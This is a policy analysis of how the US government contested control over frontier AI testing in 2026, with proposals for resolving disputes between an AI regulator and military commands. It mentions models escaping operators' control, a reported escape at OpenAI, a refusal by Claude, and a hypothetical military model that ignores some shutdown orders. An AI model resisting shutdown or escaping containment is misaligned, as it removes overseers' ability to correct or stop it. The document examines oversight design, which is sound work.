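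Finally, AI changes much faster than aircraft or medicines. The House's aviation bill would give the military until 2031 to fit collision-prevention equipment. Even the Health Secretary's 45-day deadline for recognising a military emergency is twice as long as the gap between Anthropic's two releases in September 2026. A developer can also update a model overnight after it has been approved, whereas an approved drug keeps the same ingredients. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. Since 2022 Congress has let it approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so that an update within the plan needs no new application. The Authority could do the same for military models, provided the plan also specified which changes would require a new test.

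## The 2026 contest over who tests frontier models

Between April and December 2026, the Trump administration gave the NSA the lead role in deciding which AI models need close government examination. CAISI, the small civilian unit that had been testing them, lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish. The President and White House officials made these changes without any new law from Congress, through one executive order, several personnel decisions and private instructions.

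The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better documented than the treatment of CAISI. The dispute went to court, where a judge's opinion set out the emails and meetings in detail. Nobody sued over CAISI, so most accounts of its treatment come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 3 March | Trump and the Pentagon bar Anthropic from government work | Court record |
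| April | The White House removes CAISI's director after four days | Removal widely reported; motive from anonymous officials |
| May | CAISI announces three testing agreements, then deletes the notice | Public; the White House's instruction from anonymous officials |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an AI order | Trump's statement; lobbying from anonymous officials |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
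| June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments | Anonymous officials |
| June | The Commerce Department blocks Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then relents | Public; internal debate from anonymous officials |
| July | CAISI's next director resigns | Public; reasons unclear |
| 27 August | The NSA says it wants access to all models | Named official |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary Accord | Published text |
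| 4 October | Trump announces a task force under the Director of National Intelligence | Trump's statement |
| October and November | CAISSI officials start answering to the White House | Anonymous officials |
| 3 December | The White House announces dates for company audits | White House statement |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare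 and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a company whose products could endanger defence systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

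More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote after both announcements.

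The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on a national-security system. That left the government with little except the claim that officials could not trust a company that criticised them. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

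A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and noted that the model had once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

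That refusal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The agency, which Lin's order identifies as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. Each court may be right about the measure before it. A refusal to sign a contract can explain why the Pentagon excluded a supplier from its own contracts, but not why the company's unrelated business with defence contractors was banned or why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude.

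On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's technology without waiting for the courts and was about two-thirds of the way through by June, MeriTalk reported, citing Michael.

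Anthropic and the Pentagon originally disagreed partly over a technical question, whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. No third party was responsible for answering it, and if Anthropic insisted on its own answer, the Pentagon could shut it out of defence work.

### Mythos and the cancelled order

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. By late May the model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The administration, which had wanted very little AI regulation, began to consider reviewing models before release.

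CAISI already did such reviews, but it lacked a leader. Also in April, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic, Hindustan Times reported. In October, CNA relayed a senior Commerce official's account to The Information that, about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, to help run CAISI. If that is right, the White House gained its influence partly at Commerce's invitation.

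Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI", he said in a statement quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). CAISI deleted the announcement within days. Gold later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff received no explanation.

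Trump then cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, saying that the order might weaken America's lead in AI. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, talked him out of it. Neither Cairncross nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the order, knew beforehand. Sacks argued in part that the leading laboratories had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, the kind of agreement that the White House had just told CAISI to stop advertising.

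Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so Sacks and his allies seem to have done little to weaken it in the meantime. The Next Web describes a draft that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting requirements on developers, neither of which is in the signed order. The cut in the government's access from 90 days to 30 also suggests that the order shrank, but much of that may have happened before the cancelled ceremony.

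### The June order and CAISI's silence

Executive Order 14409 made the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security jointly responsible for the voluntary testing framework. Under the text in the Federal Register, they only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The NSA decides which models are covered based on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape its operators' control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

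The order assigned the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget. The Service also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

About a week after the signing, Hindustan Times reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Some in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Gold's sources also said that CAISI had to stay out of meetings with other agencies. This instruction is harder to explain than the publication ban, since sharing test results in those meetings would not in itself have made them public.

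Under its deadlines, the order should have taken about two months to put into effect. CAISSI was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The GLM-5.2 assessment was an exception. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August.

### Blocking and unblocking Mythos

The government's most forceful act of the summer was to impose export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The controls did not depend on CAISI's tests or the voluntary framework. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to release its newest model only to partners the government had approved.

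The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, but Transformer attributes them to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Fall was reportedly briefed, and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

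Anthropic called the government's action overblown and said it lacked a technical basis. OpenAI objected that the approach was unsustainable. The administration settled with both, and the models went on general release.

The Pentagon's older dispute with Anthropic was also still having effects. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency's staff could no longer use the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the dispute had cut off some of the department's own staff.

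### From voluntary access to the December deadlines

On 27 August, the day of Lin's ruling, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that access could mean using a company's own service, running a model inside a government system, or using a model to test classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. He indicated that the NSA wanted the models both to carry out the testing order and, as a customer, to acquire better tools for itself.

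That month the White House also told developers that the programme would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw these models after a mistake. The exclusion is convenient for their developers, though it may just reflect the difficulty of running a confidential scheme for software that will soon be public.

After the July escapes at OpenAI and elsewhere, the President turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to layers of control, including internal evaluations, an outside audit and review by each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories differ from the companies that CAISSI tests. Meta and Nvidia signed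 the Accord but have no testing agreement, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Michael, who had written the memorandum against Anthropic, is one of three other officials leading it, and all of them report to Trump and Wiles. The named leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but nobody from Commerce.

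On 12 October CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In an Associated Press story four weeks later, two former officials said that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts differ on how formal the change was, but they come from different people with different interests, so they are probably right that some CAISSI staff were to report to the White House. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

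On 3 December the White House announced dates for the Accord, CNA reported. The companies have promised the President they will meet these dates, but missing one would not break any law. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

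In the newest report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no source, but the account fits an earlier complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If both are right, a nominally voluntary scheme has become close to licensing, without published standards or a way to appeal.

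VandeHei also describes a case where secrecy seems justified. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all three did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, though these posed no immediate threat.

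### What each camp wanted

Commerce officials argued that companies would cooperate less with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon. Their supporters told Gold that only CAISI had suitable staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work. The predicted drop in cooperation has not happened so far, since three leading developers took their encryption findings to the NSA. But they also took them to CAISI, and after the export controls in June they knew what might happen to a company that fell out with the government, so their continued cooperation is poor evidence that they trust the new arrangement.

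National-security officials thought intelligence agencies should be involved before the release of any model able to break into computers on its own. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Bessent was especially worried about banks and critical infrastructure. Press accounts differ on how closely the two men were allied. Hindustan Times presents the June order as a win for both, but Politico, cited by Frazier, reported that Bessent stepped in because Cairncross was moving too slowly.

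The encryption episode is this camp's best argument, because the NSA has far more code-breaking expertise than any civilian body. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of testing top models, but that is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, or with what Gold's sources say about its staff. The NSA's advantage is in cyber work, which is how the June order defined the problem.

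Sacks and other industry-minded advisers cared more about how much testing there was than about who did it. They feared that an overzealous process under any agency would slow American companies while the lead over China was narrow. They won the cancellation in May and broadly succeeded in keeping what followed voluntary. But they did not prevent the export controls, which disrupted two product launches more than a 30-day review would have.

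The developers mostly wanted CAISI to stay in charge. OpenAI asked for it to have more money and responsibility, and told officials that it should keep its powers. Companies have an interest in a tester that can't stop a release. They also complained, reasonably, that they did not know which models the June order covered. But some of the pressure for a stronger government role came from inside the industry. More than 1,300 senior employees of technology companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

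### Which causes fit the record

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the model it was using, but security officials and the Treasury wanted more checks on models that companies were about to release. The dispute was therefore only partly between security agencies that wanted AI quickly and civilian testers that wanted delay.

Blame explains both positions. If criminals used a new model to attack a bank, the Treasury and the NSA would have to answer for it, while a late product launch would do them almost no harm. When the Pentagon is the customer, the restriction hurts it directly. A defence tester may therefore be strict with products for the public and lenient with its own tools, so a good record on public products would be weak evidence of how strictly it tests its own.

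Overlapping powers are another explanation that fits the record well. No statute assigned the testing of frontier models, so Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House cyber office could each claim the job. Some of the overlap was deliberate, however. Trump's order created a second testing process when CAISI already had agreements with all five developers concerned, and the White House could have named a single tester if it had wanted one.

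Secrecy gave the security officials an advantage, though it also means the evidence for this is thin. Once CAISI could not publish or attend meetings, other agencies and Congress had less reason to treat it as the expert, and outsiders could not compare its results with the NSA's. But officials may have imposed the halt mainly to avoid confusion while they designed the new process, and then seen no reason to lift it.

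CAISI had fewer resources than its rivals but no fewer supporters. OpenAI backed it, and a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it by law and double its funding to $20 million a year. In July, Kratsios told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. This support did not restore CAISI's right to publish. Allies in Congress help an agency most when its opponents need a new law, but the White House could act against CAISI without one.

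The government depended on a few AI suppliers, which limited how far it could take a dispute with any of them. Weeks after calling Anthropic a security risk, officials were discussing how to use its Mythos model, and the NSA sought access while its parent department was removing the company's products. Anthropic, in turn, needed the government's permission to sell the model. Both sides therefore had reasons to settle in June, and the settlement did not require a finding on whether the model was safe.

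Emergencies sped up the contest but did not determine who would benefit. The alarm over Mythos, a hacking model, predictably strengthened the security officials. The July escape at OpenAI was a containment failure and might have strengthened CAISI, but the President instead asked companies to police themselves and put an intelligence chief in charge of coordination.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the President was the final judge. One conversation with Sacks was reportedly enough to stop an order that two senior officials had prepared, and Trump revived it less than two weeks later. He also chose which officials would lead the task force. Every camp therefore had more to gain from reaching him than from evaluating models better.

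#### Personalities and the feud with Anthropic

A rival explanation is that the wrong people held the jobs. Cairncross had no technical background in cybersecurity, several officials doubted that he could handle the subject, and Sacks still had influence but no longer held the post. With other people, the May order might well have gone ahead. But Frazier also cites John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who warned when Congress created the cyber director's office that it had few powers of its own and would depend on the President's confidence. Personalities matter more in an office designed that way. The White House replaced Cairncross in November, and according to VandeHei the NSA was still slowing models in December, so the arrangement seems to have outlasted him, though a few weeks is limited evidence.

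The feud with Anthropic explains some events well. It is the most likely reason for Burns's removal, and it may have made officials more willing to block Mythos. It cannot explain why CAISI had to delete an announcement about three of Anthropic's competitors, or why the White House restricted OpenAI's release. It also doesn't explain why CAISSI lost even more of its independence from the White House in the autumn, when Anthropic signed the Accord and Trump had already said he no longer considered the company a threat.

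Personalities and the feud therefore explain particular decisions better than they explain the overall direction. Everyone involved answered to the same President, so structural causes are hard to separate from his preferences. A President who favoured civilian testing could have used the same powers to put CAISI in charge, and the next President still could.

#### A body without formal independence

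CAISI never had formal independence, so in 2026 officials could dismiss its director, silence it and redirect its staff without breaking any rule against doing so. The case shows what can happen to a safety tester that has no legal protection.

The episode is much weaker evidence of what legal protection would have achieved. A removal clause did not stop the White House from directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and since *Slaughter* such a clause would not protect the head of a CAISSI with binding powers. A legal duty to send test results to Congress would at least have made the June halt illegal, rather than just a private instruction, but someone at CAISSI would still have had to defy the White House to comply.

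## Rules for settling a clash between regulator and command

When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, no law gave anyone the job of settling the question. Congress could close that gap by specifying in the Authority's statute who may stop a command from using a model and who may overrule that decision.

### Consent, holds and overrides

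The strictest rule would require both the Authority and the command to consent before the command used a model. Carelessness by one body alone could not put a dangerous model into service, but either body could block a useful model by refusing or failing to answer. The rule would also hold back some models that society would be better off using, as the earlier numerical example showed. One unexpected advantage is that the Pentagon would have a reason to support the Authority's budget, because an understaffed Authority would hold up the armed forces.

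A milder rule would let the Authority impose a hold that lapses after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to limit the delay from a needless hold. The command might hand over records slowly and wait for the hold to expire, so the period should start only once the Authority has a working copy of the model and its test results. The Authority should also need new evidence to impose a second hold on the same version, so that it can't keep renewing the hold indefinitely.

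Congress could also let the President overrule the Authority, but only personally, in writing and with notice to Congress. Covert action already works roughly this way. Since 1991 the President has had to approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. In an emergency the written finding can come up to 48 hours after the decision, but it cannot approve something that has already happened. Congress added that limit after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a retroactive finding for an arms shipment to Iran and his national security adviser later destroyed the finding.

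Requiring the President to sign each override personally makes one elected official answerable, and it discourages trivial requests because the signature is hard to get. But it gives the last word to someone with no technical training, usually acting on the advice of the command's own superiors. The statute should also forbid the President to delegate the override. Under the 1956 agreement on nuclear weapons, commanders could themselves declare the emergency that entitled them to take the bombs.

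### Evidence and dissent

These rules are of little use to a regulator that can't examine the model. Security clearances can take months, so the Authority would need cleared staff with a statutory right of access before any dispute began. The President could still withdraw their clearances.

A joint technical board could reduce disputes. Experts from the Authority and the command would run the tests together and write one report that listed agreed and disputed facts separately. But the board might hide a serious disagreement behind vague wording, and the Pentagon could probably send more specialists than the Authority. Both sides would also need the same right of appeal. In 1946, the Military Liaison Committee had a right of appeal that the civilian commission lacked.

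An official who loses the argument can still record a dissent, but it matters who keeps the record. In September 2026, the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Launches Desperate Cover-Up After Bombshell Leak* relayed a Washington Post report that several senior commanders had formally objected to Defense Secretary Hegseth's order keeping some troops in the Middle East longer. They entered these objections, called "non-concurs", in an orders book on the Pentagon's secret network. After the objections leaked, the Pentagon took documents associated with the book off that network, according to the Post's unnamed sources. A spokesman did not deny it.

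The Authority should send any dissent to a congressional committee on the day it is signed. A public dissent puts more pressure on a command, and the Authority could keep its reasons classified so that an enemy would not learn which weakness to exploit.

### A court that can see secret evidence

Letting a court decide has become more attractive since *Slaughter*, because the President cannot dismiss federal judges who have life tenure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reads classified evidence when the government applies to spy on people inside the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let a command start an urgent task and defend its decision to the court within a week.

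The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 it repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found had no sound legal basis. An AI court would need the Authority to argue against the command, and Congress would have to permit this explicitly.

Judges would also be reluctant to decide whether a model is safe enough for a military operation. They would be better able to check whether the command had run a test the statute required and whether the model had passed.

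### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress itself approve the government's riskiest uses of AI. Like Davidson and colleagues, O'Keefe worries that obedient AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse unlawful orders. A few such systems might eventually do the work of a whole department. Choosing those systems would then matter at least as much as choosing the department's head, whom the Senate must confirm.

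The process would have four steps.

1. Congress lists the government functions most open to abuse, which O'Keefe calls "Protected Use Cases", and bans AI from them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home.
2. The same law approves some things in advance, such as narrow AI systems and the testing and development of new ones. Congress also provides generous funding for prototypes.
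3. For any other system, the President sends Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and what changes they may make.
4. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and votes on it as an ordinary bill. It can add an expiry date, or provide that breaking a condition cancels the approval.

Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would get its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure computers for classified proposals.

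O'Keefe favours reviewing each system because Congress can't foresee every design choice that affects safety. Judging a particular system is easier than defining good behaviour for all of them. O'Keefe accepts the objection that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, but thinks that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous.

The process would be useless in a ten-day emergency, but O'Keefe's list is mostly domestic functions, where few new systems are that urgent. Defending a military network against a foreign attack would probably fall outside the list.

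The proposal also holds up better under *Slaughter* than most of the other devices, because a President would need a new law to lift the ban and could not do it by replacing an official. Its penalties are weaker, because the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute and the President could pardon anyone convicted. Companies might still hesitate to break the ban, since a later administration could bring charges over conduct from the previous few years.

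### How the Inspector General Act handles a conflict

Congress has written one rule for a conflict between defence secrecy and outside scrutiny. An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse within their own agency and reports to both its head and Congress. There are 70 inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An agency's head normally may not stop their work, but Congress made an exception for the Pentagon in 1982. The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*.

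1. The inspector general decides to begin, continue or complete an audit or investigation, read certain records or issue a subpoena.
2. The Defense Secretary may forbid this if the work requires information on one of five subjects: sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, other Pentagon units' criminal investigations related to national security, or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.
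3. The Secretary must first determine that the ban is necessary to preserve the country's national security interests.
4. The inspector general has 30 days to send a statement to the armed services committees and other committees of Congress. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

The procedure's best feature is that the official whose work the Secretary stopped reports first, so Congress doesn't have to rely on the Secretary to learn of the ban. But the fifth subject is very broad, the ban has no expiry date, and the committees have no vote on it. They may also wait two months for the reasons, whereas the CIA's director has to explain a similar ban within seven days.

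#### How often officials have used it

The public record shows no case of a Defense Secretary using the power to prohibit an inspector general's work. For *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009), the Government Accountability Office asked the inspectors general of seven agencies with similar rules and found one case, at the Justice Department. On 23 January 1998, the Attorney General postponed a report about the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contras and crack cocaine because it could have exposed a continuing drug investigation. The inspector general told Congress the same day. The Attorney General lifted the ban in July, and the inspector general published the report unchanged eight days later.

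The nominee for Pentagon inspector general told senators that the Defense Secretary had never used the power (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Questions for Jon T. Rymer*, 2013). No later use seems to have become public, though the law doesn't require anyone to publish the notices.

Secretaries may have avoided using the power because they would have to explain themselves to Congress. Inspectors general may also have avoided subjects a Secretary might block. There is recent evidence for both explanations.

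In December 2025 the inspector general's office published its finding that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by discussing planned strikes in Yemen on Signal (Michigan Public, 2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee received a classified version (TRT World, *Pentagon rejects watchdog finding that Hegseth exposed Yemen strike plans on Signal*). In May 2026 the office decided on its own initiative to examine how the military had chosen targets for its strikes on boats in the Caribbean (Bloomberg Government, *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean*, 2026). Both inquiries probably required operational plans, so Hegseth could have tried to stop them.

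But in April 2026 the Pentagon's new inspector general, Platte Moring, declined to investigate Army helicopter flights near the musician Kid Rock's home and over a protest against the President. Hegseth had publicly supported the pilots, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights*. Moring wrote that Hegseth had decided not to pursue the matter and that "my office will not investigate the Secretary's decision", according to *DOD Inspector General refuses to investigate Kid Rock flyover* by CREW, the advocacy group that had asked for the inquiry.

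There is no sign that Hegseth used the formal power in that case, and the flights don't obviously fit any of the five subjects. Because Moring gave way without a ban, the duty to notify Congress never arose. A rule that applies only when there is a formal order can't reveal this kind of deference.

Congress also has to choose carefully which committees receive notice. Senator Grassley (2026), who had spent years examining a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, complained to Moring in June that the inspector general's office was in effect denying the Judiciary Committee any role in overseeing the department. The Authority's statute should name at least one committee outside defence and intelligence to receive notice.

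### Ten days and a failed shutdown test

Suppose a command expects a foreign attack on its supply networks in ten days. It has retrained a commercial model on classified data to find and repair weaknesses in those networks. On the day the warning arrives, the model keeps working after 6 of 200 orders to shut down. At that rate, if operators later tried to stop it ten times, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one order failed. Retraining the model to fix this would take three weeks, but in five days engineers could build a separate switch that cuts power to the computers running it.

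The table shows what happens in the case under three designs: a full exemption for military AI, a rule requiring consent from both bodies, and a 14-day hold that the President can override.

| Day | Full exemption | Consent of both | Presidential override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers tell their commander about the failure | Testers also tell the Authority | Testers also tell the Authority |
| 2 | The commander accepts the risk and starts the model | The Authority's cleared staff repeat the test and confirm the failure | The Authority confirms the failure and imposes a hold |
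| 4 | The model is repairing all the networks | The Authority asks for the switch and a limit to one network; the command accepts only the switch | The Defense Secretary asks for an override; engineers start on the switch |
| 6 | Repairs continue | Talks continue while engineers build the switch | The President signs a 30-day override that requires the switch |
| 7 | Repairs continue | Talks continue | Named committees receive the order and the Authority's objection |
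| 9 | Repairs continue | The switch works, but the two bodies still disagree about the limit | The switch works and the model starts |
| 10 | The networks have had eight days of repairs | The model is still off | The networks have had one day of repairs |

Full exemption best protects the command from the attack. If the model works properly, the commander made the right choice. The commander answers for that choice only to superiors, because nobody else knows about the failed test. The developer may not know either, so it could keep selling the original model to hospitals and banks without checking for the same fault.

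Under the consent rule, the Authority knows as much as the command, but it is unclear which of them is accountable. If the attack succeeds, the command can blame the Authority for refusing, and the Authority can blame the command for rejecting its terms. The model also stays off until they agree, so the Authority has the stronger position as the deadline approaches and might insist on a condition that the command had good reason to reject.

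Under the override, the President makes the decision and is answerable for it, and the committees know of it three days before the expected attack. They can question the decision but would have to pass a law to reverse it. The command gets a safer system but loses seven days of repairs, which could be enough to lose the network.

If Congress copied the Inspector General Act's notice deadlines, the committees might not learn of an override until day 36, when it would expire. They might not receive the President's reasons until day 66.

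### When the President can dismiss the regulator

The main objection to these rules is that a President could get the same result more easily by dismissing the Authority's head on day 4 and naming an acting one, who could lift the hold the next morning. *Slaughter* probably makes the dismissal lawful if the Authority has binding powers. The command could then use the model without an override, and nobody would have to notify Congress.

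A head who fears dismissal may lift the hold after just a phone call. Even officials whose job is to be independent may defer to the President. Before his confirmation, Moring told senators that if his own legal judgment differed from the President's, he would comply with the 2025 executive order that forbids officials to contradict the President's reading of the law (Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Platte B. Moring III*).

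A President may also ignore a notice rule. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, and the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2022 Congress increased the information it must receive. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, with immediate effect. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the President could give notice and dismiss them again.

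Congress could make dismissing the head of the Authority less useful by automatically banning the use of any model that fails a shutdown test until the model passes or the President signs an override. The ban would not depend on a hold from the Authority, so dismissing the head would not lift it. Without an override, a new head would have to certify that the model had passed, and the test records would contradict the certificate.

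Making the Authority a commission would add another obstacle, because the general law on vacancies lets Presidents name acting heads for many agencies but not acting members of independent commissions. A President who removed all the Authority's members would have nobody left to sign the certificate, so using the override would be easier.

The Authority's staff could also be required to report each failed test to Congress within a day, before the head decided anything. Anyone who later lifted a hold would have to give written reasons. If the head changed position after a call from the White House, there would then be much the same record as for an override.

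That record would let a later Congress or court establish who knew about the failure. Even a short delay can improve the decision. In the invented case, it gives engineers time to build the switch. Prompt notice lets the committees hold a closed hearing or threaten the command's funding while it still matters. But a majority that supports the President may do nothing, and members who learn of the problem from a classified notice can't freely tell the public.

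None of these measures can stop a President who is willing to break the law, or recover copies of a model that has escaped its operators. They also fail if the command hides the original test, because nobody outside the command would know an override was needed. Congress should therefore make named officers personally responsible for reporting failed tests to the Authority, with criminal penalties for concealing one.
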